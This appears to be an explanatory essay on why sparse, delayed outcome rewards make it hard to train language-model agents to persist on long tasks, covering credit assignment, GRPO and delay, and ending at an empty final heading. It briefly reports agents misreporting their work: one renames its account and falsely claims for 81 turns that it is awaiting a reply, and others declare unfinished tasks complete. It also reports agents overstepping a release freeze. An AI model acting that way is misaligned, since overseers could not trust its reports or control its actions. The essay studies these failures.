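# Sparse and delayed reward as an obstacle to training persistent effort on long tasks

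## What does it mean to train an AI to keep trying?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by scoring what it does. The program acts, receives a score, and changes a little so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. But the score often gives little indication of which actions earned it. Marvin Minsky described this problem in 1961, explaining that a success follows from a vast number of separate decisions and the learner has to divide the credit among them. Researchers call this credit assignment.

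The difficulty matters more now that AI developers use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents, programs that work through a task on their own by running code, searching files and sending messages. Many people want to give these agents tasks that take weeks or months, with a single result at the end. It is an open question whether a single late reward can train a model to keep working through setbacks, and whether anything else can.

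### How a reward changes a model

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that takes actions in an environment, may receive a reward after each one, and learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the agent is a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is the text so far, and an action is a stretch of writing or a tool call. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

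Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The trainers run the model on it sixteen times and get sixteen different rollouts, because the model picks its words partly at random. Five of the fixes pass a test program. The training algorithm then makes the actions in those five rollouts more likely and the actions in the other eleven less likely, and the trainers move on to the next task. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, in similar terms. The mathematics of REINFORCE determines how much a model can learn from a single reward.

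The update depends only on behaviour that appears in the rollouts. If the model gives up after the first failed fix in all sixteen, even a large reward for persisting has no effect. If it persists in some and quits in others but both kinds score the same on average, the update won't consistently make either behaviour more likely. To train a model to keep trying, the trainers need rollouts in which it sometimes keeps trying, and those rollouts need to score higher on average than the ones in which it quits.

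Earlier training of chat models hardly raised the issue because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, each attempt ended after one response, which got one score. An agent takes many steps, and their general formula gives it a task reward on completion, an optional smaller reward for progress at a given step, and zero otherwise. Trainers who use a pure outcome reward drop the progress reward, so nearly every step earns zero.

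### Sparse, delayed, and slow

People often confuse three properties that the reward for a long task can have. It may be sparse, meaning that few steps receive any reward. It may be delayed in steps, meaning that the agent makes many decisions between an action and its reward. It may also be delayed in calendar time, meaning that the trainers wait days or months for the result, even if the agent makes few decisions in that time.

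Pignatelli and colleagues note that researchers often confuse delay with sparsity. Delay, in their account, is the distance between an action and its outcome, and an agent's actions can still produce outcomes very frequently when that distance is long. Sparsity is a lack of influence, meaning that the outcome stays the same whatever the agent does, except in a few rare cases. Their measure of distance counts steps and ignores how long each step lasts, so elapsed time has to be recorded separately.

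| Task | Sparse? | Delayed in steps? | Delayed in calendar time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a four-digit code, with an instant answer to each guess | Yes | No | No |
| Adjusting a simulated boiler, where each temperature score reflects the setting of sixty adjustments ago | No | Yes | No |
| Making a single price forecast, which the trainers score six months later | No | No | Yes |
| Writing a proof of several thousand steps, which a program checks in seconds once it is complete | Yes | Yes | No |

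The remedies also differ. A faster computer shortens the wait for the boiler's score, but sixty adjustments still separate cause from effect. With the forecast, better credit assignment does not shorten the wait for the answer.

Pignatelli and colleagues describe two forms of delay in steps. Sometimes an early action leads to reward only if the right later actions follow, as when an agent in a maze has to pick up a key before it can open a door. In other cases, little the agent does between the early action and the reward matters, and the learner has to ignore all of it. Most credit-assignment methods give more credit to the actions closest to the result, which is wrong in the second case.

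### Six months of failed deliveries

A task can have all three properties at once. Suppose an online retailer's delivery software fails on 4 of every 100 orders, by using a wrong address, missing a delivery slot or losing track of a parcel. The company gives an AI agent access to the code and logs, lets it write to the warehouse staff, and gives it six months to lower the failure rate. The agent's only reward comes at the end and depends on the number of failures in month six.

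The figures are invented to give a sense of scale. At 200 actions a day, the agent takes about 36,000 actions before the reward arrives, and useful and wasted actions all receive the same reward. Luck also affects the reward, since a snowstorm in month six raises the failure rate whatever the agent did in month two.

The length of this task depends on how it is measured. It lasts six calendar months and involves about 36,000 decisions. If each action takes 500 tokens to write, it also involves about 18 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A competent engineer might need half a year, or two weeks if most of the failures share one cause. These measures of a task's horizon also differ in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark, a simulated vending business, whose runs exceed 20 million tokens of simple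 decisions, and another that sets time limits of up to eight hours. The paper also distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations.

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. They distinguish this from long context (how much text a model can attend to at once) and long-term memory (whether information survives from one step or session to a later one). *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that no universal definition will work, because different kinds of task, such as web and coding tasks, run on such different scales. Either way, a horizon figure means little without its unit. The "time horizon" that often appears in news about AI progress is the length of task that a model completes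 at some fixed success rate, such as 50%. Length here means how long the task would take a person, so a model with a ten-hour time horizon need not have run for ten hours.

### Effort as observable behaviour

Persistent effort means continuing to work competently toward an assigned goal, through setbacks, until the agent meets the goal or has good reason to stop. It is a description of behaviour and carries no claim about feelings. Nate Soares took the same line about "wanting" in a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*: an AI wants an outcome, in his sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and past many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. (Whether wanting of this kind comes along with ability is a dispute of its own.)

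In the delivery case, suppose the agent finds in week two that a faulty address parser causes a quarter of the failures, and fixes it. The next cause is harder. Two fixes fail, the logs are useless, and a warehouse manager does not answer. An agent with persistent effort adds its own logging, writes to the manager again and tries a third fix. An agent that under-persists reports the parser fix as a success and stops. One that over-persists keeps rewriting a module when the remaining failures come from a carrier's system, or pushes its changes through a release freeze. An agent that establishes that the rest of the problem lies with the carrier, reports this and stops has not under-persisted.

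A long run is not a sign of effort either. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker where to find some code. It changed its own account name to the coworker's, sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

*Push Your Agent* (2026) offers a stricter definition that a program can apply, under which an agent persists if it continues until an external check confirms that it has completed the required number of items. The paper acknowledges that its approach does not directly apply where only a human can judge progress, and only at the end, and that coding tasks mix persistence with skill at coding and navigating a codebase. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes five senses of "persistence", most of them about memory, permissions or resuming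 a paused job. It finds the public evidence much stronger for completing bounded episodes than for managing obligations over weeks or months.

Ability, by contrast, is what the model can achieve when it tries. The distinction is not exact. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence as itself a capability, alongside "dexterity" and "adaptability", and proposes small tests for such precursors. This is partly right, since holding on to a goal through 36,000 actions takes memory and judgement. But a model that cannot find the third fix needs different training from one that could find it but stops looking, so it is worth trying to tell the two apart.

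### A test, and its faults

One way to test whether a model falls short for lack of effort is to run it twice on the same set of tasks. On the second run, whenever the model stops, the tester either tells it to continue or checks its claim to have finished and sends it back if the claim is false. If the model does much better the second time, the original shortfall was partly one of effort, because the model already had the ability to do the extra work. For example, if it completes 30 of 100 tasks on the first run and 55 on the second, it seems to have had the ability to do the extra 25 all along. The test doesn't show why it failed the other 45.

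*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) describes agents that made further gains when they had to continue past the point where they would have stopped. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a simpler method, in which the user asks a model that has declared a large task finished whether it completed the full instructions. The model typically answers at once that it did not. This suggests the model could recognise the gap when asked, though according to the post, it is unclear for many of its examples how far the cause is alignment and how far capability.

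Telling a model to continue also implies that the work is unfinished, which a more able model might have noticed unaided. A checker who lists what is missing helps even more. Extra turns also help because a model that is more or less guessing will find the right fix more often in ten tries than in two. A fair comparison would therefore spend the same number of turns on fresh attempts.

A failure to improve is just as hard to interpret. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, the gains shrank as runs grew longer and varied with how hard the tasks were for the model, and one agent ended up repeating the same sentences in a loop. An agent that doesn't improve may lack the ability, or the instruction to continue may have produced activity but no useful work. Continuing can also break work that was already correct. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*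 (2026) compares models trained with different horizon lengths. On one easy task, the 8K model succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while the 16K model, which kept going for much longer, succeeded in 3 of 8. On another, the 16K model often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then got stuck correcting it or broke the script. Eight attempts is a very small sample, and the models differed in training rather than in instructions, but an average over many tasks could easily hide this kind of damage.

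Some stops can't be classified with confidence. An agent that wrongly decides a task is impossible has both misjudged it and given up. Another may stop early because of its harness, the software that runs its tools and manages its memory. So a large improvement is decent evidence that some ability went unused, but its size does not measure the shortfall in effort. For the delivery agent, the test in its pure form is nearly useless, because a second run takes another six months at a company that the first run has already changed.

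### The argument

The worry about late rewards comes down to an argument with three premises.

1. A model can gain the ability to do long tasks from pretraining (its first training, on a huge body of text) and from training on short tasks.
2. Only the outcomes of long tasks can reinforce sustained effort on long tasks.
3. Outcomes that arrive after days or months are too few and too uninformative to do this.

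A trained agent can therefore stop trying before it reaches the best result it is capable of. The company might get an agent that could reduce the failure rate to 1 in 100 but accepts its own report and stops at 3 in 100.

Parts of this argument are common in the literature. On the third premise, Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), observes that a business strategy eventually produces a measurable result, but training on such results can take a lot of serial time and data points can be scarce. He also discusses cases where people fail to get expert-level research from models capable of it, for reasons that include weak evaluation. Chen and colleagues find in their survey that outcome-only signals become less informative as the horizon grows. In the comments under Soares's post, one participant says that training mostly on long-run feedback is very expensive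 even at a scale of two hours, let alone six months. On the pattern the conclusion predicts, Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) offers best guesses, mostly without argument, that AIs can often complete work that would take the best human experts many months if it is cheap to verify, and that when they fail, it is often because they don't try hard enough or give up on something they should have pursued.

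The conclusion follows only if the second premise says that long outcomes are necessary for training persistent effort, rather than just helpful. That premise is false if persistence can come from somewhere else. A model might pick it up from human writing or carry it over from hour-long tasks. The participant in the comment thread suggests another method, in which a person reviews each hour of the agent's actions and rates how well they seem to serve a six-month objective.

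The third premise contains two claims, and either could be false without the other. The claim that outcomes are "too few" is mostly about how long they take to arrive, while the claim that they are "too uninformative" is mostly about the number of steps and the sparsity of reward. A company that could simulate ten thousand delivery firms overnight would have plenty of outcomes, but each would still be a single number for 36,000 actions.

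So the third premise depends on how much a model can learn from a single reward at the end, what changes when the result takes days or months to arrive, and whether intermediate rewards can show which steps mattered. The second depends on whether a judge can reward good work before anyone knows the outcome, whether persistence can be trained directly, and whether a model that becomes able to do long tasks also becomes motivated to do them. The first two premises both depend on how far training on short tasks can prepare a model for long ones, since short training might supply the ability, the effort, or both. Finding out whether current models stop too early would test the conclusion, but it wouldn't show which premise was responsible.

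## How much can a single reward at the end teach?

Part of the third premise is that late outcomes carry too little information to train sustained effort. How much a model can learn from one final score depends on how the training algorithm uses it.

### One score for every token

In REINFORCE, the trainers average the following quantity over many rollouts and move the model's weights a small distance in that direction:

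R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here τ is a rollout and R(τ) is its reward. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to its action at step t, given the text so far, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. Each step therefore adds a push towards repeating its action, with a strength scaled by R(τ), which is the same for every step in the rollout.

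If all rewards are positive, every push is upward, for bad attempts as well as good ones. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, and the difference is the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The trainers run the model G times, collect the rewards r₁ to r_G, and give rollout i the advantage

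Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

In the earlier bug-fixing example, five of sixteen attempts passed. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so GRPO gives each passing attempt an advantage of about +1.48 and each failing one about −0.67.

Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. Suppose a passing attempt spent forty steps rewriting an unrelated module, undid the changes, and then found a one-line fix. The tokens in those forty steps each get +1.48, the same as the tokens in the fix. If a failing attempt located the bug but mistyped the repair, the tokens it used to locate the bug still get −0.67 each.

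Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, complained about learning from a single final reward in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called it "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long attempt yields only one number, which the algorithm then applies to every token, including those in wrong turns.

The method works because much of this misplaced credit cancels out, leaving credit that is about right on average but very noisy in any one update. Suppose that reading a certain log file has no effect on success, and the model happens to read it in two of the five passing rollouts and four of the eleven failing ones. The pushes add up to about +0.3, so the update makes reading the file slightly more likely. If one more failing rollout had included it, the total would have been about −0.4. Over thousands of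 groups these accidents roughly cancel, while an action that lowers the chance of success is pushed down more than up.

A longer rollout contains more actions whose accidental credit has to cancel out. The variance of the update also depends on the baseline, on how the pushes from different actions correlate, and on which rollouts the model produces, so no multiplier based on length alone holds everywhere. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns against assuming that noise grows in a fixed proportion to length.

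### A hundred decisions in a row

Noise is a problem when the rewards in a group differ, but GRPO has a worse problem when they are all the same, because every advantage is then zero and the group provides no training signal. A simple calculation shows how quickly longer tasks can lead to this.

Suppose a task takes 100 decisions, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and the attempt passes only if all 100 are right. The chance of passing is the per-decision accuracy raised to the 100th power.

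| Accuracy per decision | Chance that an attempt passes | Groups of 16 with no pass | Information in one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.07% | 0.95 bits |
| 97% | 4.8% | 46% | 0.28 bits |
| 95% | 0.6% | 91% | 0.05 bits |
| 90% | 0.003% | 99.96% | 0.0004 bits |

When a model gets each step right 99% of the time, almost every group of sixteen full attempts provides an outcome gradient. When its accuracy per step falls to 95%, there is no success in 91% of groups, and those groups provide no outcome gradient.

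The last column measures how unpredictable a result is. If p is the chance of passing, a pass/fail result carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, with a maximum of one bit when p is 0.5. At 95% accuracy per decision, almost every attempt fails, so a failure carries less than 0.01 bits. A success carries 7.4 bits but happens only about once in 169 attempts, so the average is 0.05 bits. Grading all 100 decisions separately would supply about 29 bits per attempt, more than 500 times as much.

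These figures limit how much the results can reveal about the attempts, but they don't measure how much the model improves. When only one of sixteen attempts succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9, which pushes the model strongly toward repeating it. A graded score can also carry more than one bit, though for the delivery agent a good part of the extra information would reflect the weather in month six rather than how well the agent worked.

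The training signal also weakens in experiments with small models. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, tested the language model Qwen3.5-4B on Sudoku puzzles with a pass/fail reward at the end. It mapped how the reward changes as the model's weights move slightly away from their starting point. As the minimum number of moves rose from 5 to 10 to 15, the reward fell, and so did the difference in reward between better and worse versions of the model. A training algorithm needs that difference to determine how to adjust the weights.

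*AdaC-GRPO* (2026) calls the problem "reward starvation". On the hardest tier of its visual Sudoku puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model started with near-zero accuracy. When training concentrated on puzzles the model could sometimes solve, accuracy on that tier rose to 0.219, well above what standard GRPO achieved. So the model could learn to solve at least some of these puzzles, and ordinary training failed partly because the model had too few successes to learn from. The method needs a reliable checker and a sensible way to sort tasks by difficulty, and the paper acknowledges that this sorting may be hard to do for open-ended work.

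### What the calculation leaves out

The table assumes that each decision has the same chance of being right regardless of how the others went, and that one wrong decision ruins the whole attempt. *Agentic ESOpt* uses the same relation between accuracy and length, which it describes as schematic and not fitted to its Sudoku data.

In practice, errors cluster. Suppose the model is 99.9% accurate per decision on half of its 100-decision tasks and 90% accurate on the other half. Its average accuracy is about 95%, but it passes 45% of attempts overall, compared with 0.6% if it were 95% accurate on every task. Nearly all the passes come from the easy half. The hard half still gets almost no reward, so a high average can hide a set of tasks on which outcome training does nothing.

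Recovery changes the numbers even more. Suppose the model still gets 5% of decisions wrong, but notices and repairs four out of five of its errors before they do lasting damage. Only 1% of decisions now cause failure, and the chance of passing rises from 0.6% to 37%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance is 61%. (This ignores the extra steps that repairs take, and the new errors they can introduce.)

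The possibility of recovery makes the table too pessimistic, but it also makes the example relevant to effort. If every error is fatal, an agent has no setbacks to work through. Once errors are repairable, an agent that checks its work and tries again passes far more often than one that doesn't, so a final reward can reinforce the habit.

### Tasks that differ only in length

Real long tasks tend to be harder than short ones in several ways at once, so poor results on them don't show the effect of length alone. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate that effect by building tasks with the same decision rules and reasoning structure, varying only the number of actions the agent needs to finish.

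*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found that task length alone was enough to make training severely unstable. The paper attributes this to exploration, because the agent rarely stumbles on a complete solution, and to credit assignment. Its lay summary gives an explanation close to the calculation above, that more steps give the agent more opportunities for mistakes and make it harder to work out which earlier decisions led to the result.

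The tasks were Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation. According to a third-party index entry on the paper, *horizon length*, the researchers lengthened Sudoku by leaving more cells empty, and the web task was WebShop, a simulated online shop. The entry lists the main model as Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, and reports that the researchers checked their findings on a 4-billion-parameter model and two commercial ones, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

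Kim and colleagues then shortened the tasks from the agent's point of view in two ways. They offered macro actions, which bundle several steps into one, such as filling in several Sudoku cells in a single turn. They also broke the overall goal into subgoals. Both methods made training steadier and improved performance on the long tasks.

It is not obvious why macro actions should help. If a model gets each of 100 cells right 95% of the time, its chance of a perfect grid is still 0.6% when it fills them in bundles of five. Macro actions may help because the model reasons better about five related cells at once, or because it has fewer turns in which to lose track. The benefit of subgoals is easier to explain if each one has its own check. A stretch of 20 decisions at 95% accuracy succeeds 36% of the time, which is often enough for GRPO to learn from. But the agent then receives more than a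 single reward at the end, and the approach depends heavily on whether someone can write those checks.

Kim and colleagues found that models trained on the shortened tasks did better on longer versions at test time, without further training. They call this horizon generalization. According to the lay summary, agents trained on shorter tasks could "often" handle longer, harder ones. But the index entry reports that the model eventually collapsed when the researchers lengthened the horizon again during training. So a model may carry a skill over to a longer task and still collapse when trained on it.

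It is uncertain how far this transfer reaches. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a sharp limit in a different setting, where Qwen3-1.7B learned multi-step workflows by imitating correct actions instead of by reinforcement. After training on four-step workflows, it completed all the four-step tasks, 25% of the eight-step ones and none of the sixteen-step ones. When the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, its accuracy on each step beyond the fourth averaged 68.8% on the eight-step tasks and 50.4% on the sixteen-step ones. If the first four steps went perfectly, multiplying 68.8% accuracy across the next four would give 22% success, close to the 25% observed. In this case, then, the model failed mainly because its accuracy dropped on steps beyond the length it had practised.

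Training directly on the longer workflows changed the result. But imitation supplies the correct answer at every step, so this shows that the model could learn long workflows from detailed supervision, and does not show whether it could learn them from a final reward. The paper also cautions that its longer tasks had more accumulated material as well as more steps.

Kim and colleagues varied the number of actions a task requires. Other researchers have varied the number of turns an agent may take and found that the effect depends on the task, so none of this means that trainers should keep attempts short. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), GRPO with a fixed limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld, a benchmark of complex jobs across several apps, but hurt on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark where training also became unstable.

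*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found a similar split for web agents that learn by imitating their own successful attempts. With a limit of 20 steps, noisy credit assignment slowed learning at first, and the agents recovered only after several rounds. The long limit produced better agents in the end on a content-management site that required exploration, but the limit made little difference on a simpler Reddit-style forum. When the limit was too short, fewer attempts succeeded, which left less data for training. An agent also can't learn that a third fix often works if all its attempts end before it tries one.

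The Kim result is good evidence that required length causes trouble by itself, at least for small models on puzzles and a shopping site. A stronger model makes fewer errors per step, so the trouble probably begins at a greater length. The experiments are weaker evidence about perseverance, because an agent stuck on a Sudoku has usually made a mistake, which is a different kind of setback from an unanswered message in the delivery task.

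### Is the reward at fault, or the algorithm?

GRPO might learn slowly from final rewards because the rewards contain too little information, or because GRPO uses them poorly. Two theoretical papers address this by analyzing how many rollouts an algorithm needs if it uses the data well. The papers share several authors, and their results seem to conflict at first.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome supervision need not be statistically much harder than process supervision, in which each step gets its own reward. For example, a student who sits the same 100-question test many times, varies the answers, and hears only the total mark each time can, after enough sittings, work out by regression what each answer was worth.

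Jia and colleagues do the same with rollouts. They search a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose per-step rewards, added up, best match the totals in the data. They then fill in the missing step rewards and pass the data to an ordinary algorithm. The error in their estimate of how good any policy is stays below a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of rollouts, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, meaning how well the data represent the situations that a better policy would reach. To keep the error fixed, n has to grow as H³ times C. That is polynomial growth, and Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the likely cause is the algorithm.

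Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that must gather its own data by exploring. They give an algorithm that needs on the order of C_cov · H³ / ε² rollouts to come within ε of the best possible policy, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the functions it learns. C_cov, the coverability coefficient, is small if a single distribution over situations and actions covers well everything the available policies might do.

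They also prove that learning from outcome rewards can take exponentially more rollouts than learning from step rewards. Their example is a two-step task whose reward depends on d features of the situation. A learner that receives step rewards needs a number of rollouts that grows roughly as d², while one that receives only the total reward needs a number exponential in d. The gap grows with the complexity of the reward, and the task always has two steps, so the result doesn't show that the number of rollouts grows exponentially with task length.

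The positive and negative results are compatible because the positive ones apply only under certain conditions. Both papers require the true reward function to be among the candidates or close to one of them. Chen and colleagues make a similar assumption about the functions that predict future reward, and they acknowledge that their general algorithm relies on an optimisation that is computationally inefficient. In their two-step example, coverage must be extremely poor or another of these conditions must fail, since otherwise their upper bound would apply.

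Who collects the data also matters. Jia and colleagues assume a fixed set of rollouts that already covers the relevant situations. Chen and colleagues show that the two-stage method, in which the learner first fits a reward function and then plans with it, can fail completely when the learner explores to collect its own data. An inaccurate reward function can keep leading the learner back to places where it finds nothing to correct the error. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and predictions together.

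For long tasks, most of the difficulty is in the coverage term. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, suppose the data come from a model that is right 95% of the time, and coverage measures how well they represent a policy that is right 99% of the time. If the reward is a sum of marks, the situation at question 57 is the same whatever happened on the first 56. The better policy answers question 57 correctly 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.04 times as often as the model that produced the data, so coverage is excellent and C is about 1.04.

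If the attempt passes only when all 100 decisions are right, the total is no longer a sum of marks for separate questions. The theorems apply only to such sums, so the description of the situation has to include whether any earlier answer was wrong. The better policy completes question 100 with no wrong answers in 37% of attempts and the data do so in 0.6%, which makes C about 62. Every further hundred decisions multiplies C by 62 again. The exponential growth therefore remains as part of C, where the phrase "polynomial in H" makes it easy to overlook.

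Language-model agents can easily be in this second position. If the situation is all the text so far, two rollouts that differ in one early word never share a situation again, so coverage of situations becomes as demanding as coverage of entire rollouts. Jia and colleagues note that researchers usually consider the latter prohibitively large. A coarser description of the situation helps, because many different rollouts leave a codebase in the same condition. An algorithm that recognised this could pool what it learns from those rollouts, but GRPO in its basic form does not.

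Partial credit helps too. The delivery agent's reward counts failures over many orders, which is closer to a sum of marks than to an all-or-nothing test. But even the polynomial part of the bound grows too fast to guarantee that training is practical at this scale. Going from 100 decisions to 36,000 multiplies H³ by about 47 million. The bound gives a sufficient number of rollouts, so the true requirement may be far lower.

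*h1* (2025) proves that ordinary training methods, applied directly to full-length all-or-nothing tasks, need a batch size exponential in the task's length. The proof assumes a simplified model in which the accuracies of successive steps multiply. As a remedy, the paper proposes training on gradually longer tasks.

Final rewards can contain enough information to train long behaviour, given good coverage, partial credit and a suitable algorithm, so the third premise is too strong if it means they never can. It is much more plausible for GRPO-style training on long tasks that the model almost always fails. Step-level credit methods try to recover some of the information that such training misses by making better use of the same outcomes.

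### When perseverance earns a reward

Reward can reinforce perseverance only if some rollouts show it and those rollouts score better. Both conditions can fail for reasons that have little to do with how valuable perseverance is.

Suppose a task involves five setbacks, the model continues after each one with probability one half, and an attempt that survives all five succeeds 10% of the time. Only 3% of attempts get past the fifth setback and 0.3% succeed, so about 5% of groups of sixteen attempts contain a success. If the model instead continues after each setback 90% of the time, 59% of attempts get past all five, and 62% of groups contain a success. With the same ability, the more persistent model produces about twelve times as many groups in which training can reinforce perseverance. The habits a model brings from pretraining and shorter tasks therefore determine whether outcome training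 can start at all.

When every attempt fails, a pure outcome reward leaves the model's effort unchanged. A small penalty for each step, which trainers might add to save money, can teach the model to give up sooner. Suppose that in a group of sixteen failures, eight attempts gave up early with a total penalty of 0.01 and eight kept going with a penalty of 0.02. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation, which is only 0.005 here, so the attempts that gave up early get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. These advantages are as large as those in a group where half the attempts passed and half failed. On a task where 91% of groups contain no success, training would mostly teach the model to give up sooner.

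Training can also lead agents into unhelpful activity. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes an "echo trap" in the RAGEN study of agents, where sparse feedback on whole episodes led agents to converge on safe, repetitive behaviour. The survey presents this as one way training can fail, not as a general law. In *Agentic ESOpt*, the GRPO-trained agent took more and more unnecessary turns on Sudoku, while the paper's own method stayed close to the shortest solution. Equal credit would allow this, because the wasted turns in a successful attempt earn the same advantage as the useful ones. An agent can therefore learn to keep working without learning which work is worth continuing.

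Even when persevering improves results on average, the improvement may be hard to detect. Suppose the delivery agent stops after fixing the address parser and the failure rate settles at 3 in 100. If it keeps going, suppose it has a 30% chance of reaching 1 in 100, a 60% chance of changing nothing, and a 10% chance of breaking something and ending at 6 in 100. Persevering lowers the average to 2.7 in 100, so it is worth reinforcing. But its results vary widely, and weather and demand might move the rate by another half a percentage point in either direction. To make the difference between the two averages twice its standard error, the trainers would need about 110 runs in which the agent stops and another 110 in which it continues, and each run takes six months.

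## What changes when the result takes days or months to arrive?

The trainers could do all 220 runs at once, each at a different retailer, and have their comparison in six months instead of 110 years. But the comparison would support only one change to the model, and testing the changed model would take another six months.

This wait depends little on the number of steps. The delivery agent writes about 18 million tokens, which takes about four days at 50 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a large model. For most of the remaining time, it waits for customers to place orders, vans to deliver parcels and the warehouse manager to reply. Faster chips would shorten only the four days spent writing tokens.

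### Two updates a year

If every update has to wait for the results of the previous one, the wait determines how many updates fit into a year.

| Wait for a result | Updates in a year | Time for twelve updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 52,560 | 2 hours |
| One day | 365 | 12 days |
| Ninety days | 4 | 3 years |
| Six months | 2 | 6 years |

Twelve updates is a modest number. Suppose a model continues after a setback half the time, the trainers want it to continue 90% of the time, and each update raises the odds of continuing by a fifth. Getting there takes twelve updates. (The size of the step is invented, and the table ignores the computing time for the updates themselves.)

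The trainers could make a much larger update after each result, but the rollouts only show how the model that produced them behaves. In the earlier example of five setbacks, a model that continued half the time rarely got past the fifth, so its rollouts contain very little about what works after that point. The trainers need rollouts from a somewhat improved model to learn this.

If a task takes six months, running ten thousand rollouts in parallel instead of sixteen makes the update more accurate, because luck averages out far better. But all ten thousand results come from the same version of the model and arrive at the end of the same six months, so parallel rollouts don't shorten the wait for each update.

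### Learning from an older model's behaviour

Trainers can update the model more often by overlapping batches. If they start a new batch of ninety-day tasks every day, they get no results for the first ninety days and then one batch of results each day. They can then update the model daily, but the data is off-policy, or stale, because each batch comes from the model as it was ninety updates earlier.

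Stale data is a problem because REINFORCE assumes the rollouts come from the current model. The standard correction weights each rollout by how likely the current model is to produce it, divided by how likely the old model was. For a whole rollout, this ratio is the product of the ratios for its individual actions. If the current model is just 0.1% more likely to take each of the 36,000 actions in one of the delivery agent's rollouts, the ratio is 1.001 to the power of 36,000, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, and that rollout would far outweigh all the others. Algorithms therefore cap the ratios or apply them token by token, which keeps training stable but makes the correction inexact. A single price forecast can be just as old and cause far less trouble, because it involves far fewer tokens.

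Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor run General Reasoning, a London company that trains agents by reinforcement learning. In their conference talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), they reported that in their experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. This is one company's rule of thumb, but if it held for the delivery agent, the trainers could make eight updates during each six-month rollout, or sixteen a year instead of two.

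Chengxi Taylor acknowledged that rollouts lasting weeks would exceed the limit, leaving the training chips idle until the results came in. She suggested training on a learned estimate of the final result before the rollout ends, which keeps the chips busy but introduces any bias in the estimate.

### Will the current methods stretch to longer tasks?

Nathan Lambert discussed training on tasks with feedback after hours or days in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, which he wrote for his AI newsletter, Interconnects, when OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, was still new. He estimated that training then used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per attempt at a maths or coding problem, and that the attempts people hoped to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million. The delivery agent's 18 million tokens fall within that range.

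Lambert's optimism rests partly on precedent. Many researchers once thought that training models on maths and code would require grading the intermediate steps, but simpler methods prevailed. For simple methods to prevail on much longer tasks too, he argued, algorithms would have to assign credit across millions of tokens from a reward at the end, and learn stably from outdated rollouts arriving from many environments at different times. He saw these as extensions of problems that laboratories were already solving, with somewhat bigger infrastructure challenges.

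Lambert nevertheless leaned slightly towards pessimism, partly because of how OpenAI seemed to have trained Deep Research, which generates millions of tokens per query. OpenAI's launch post said the model was trained on tasks requiring a browser and Python, with the same methods as OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1. Lambert inferred that this training made the model more reliable at the individual parts of a long job, while prompting and longer running times put the parts together.

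The inference rests on a short description. If it is right, it would give some support to the third premise, because it suggests that training on the final result of long work was hard enough that OpenAI did something else. It would also weaken the second premise, because the agent did long work anyway.

Lambert's other reason was that reinforcement learning needs many tries. Models see many similar maths problems repeatedly, and researchers in older areas of reinforcement learning build simulators where huge numbers of agents practise in parallel. Both approaches are possible less often as the real problem gets harder. He also worried that a sparser reward leaves more room for over-optimisation, since training can change more of the intermediate tokens in ways hard to detect.

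The Taylors' 2026 talk still lists sparse rewards and credit assignment as problems for long tasks. Its eight-update limit suggests that overlapping batches help much less when rollouts take months than when they take hours.

### What a six-month trial costs

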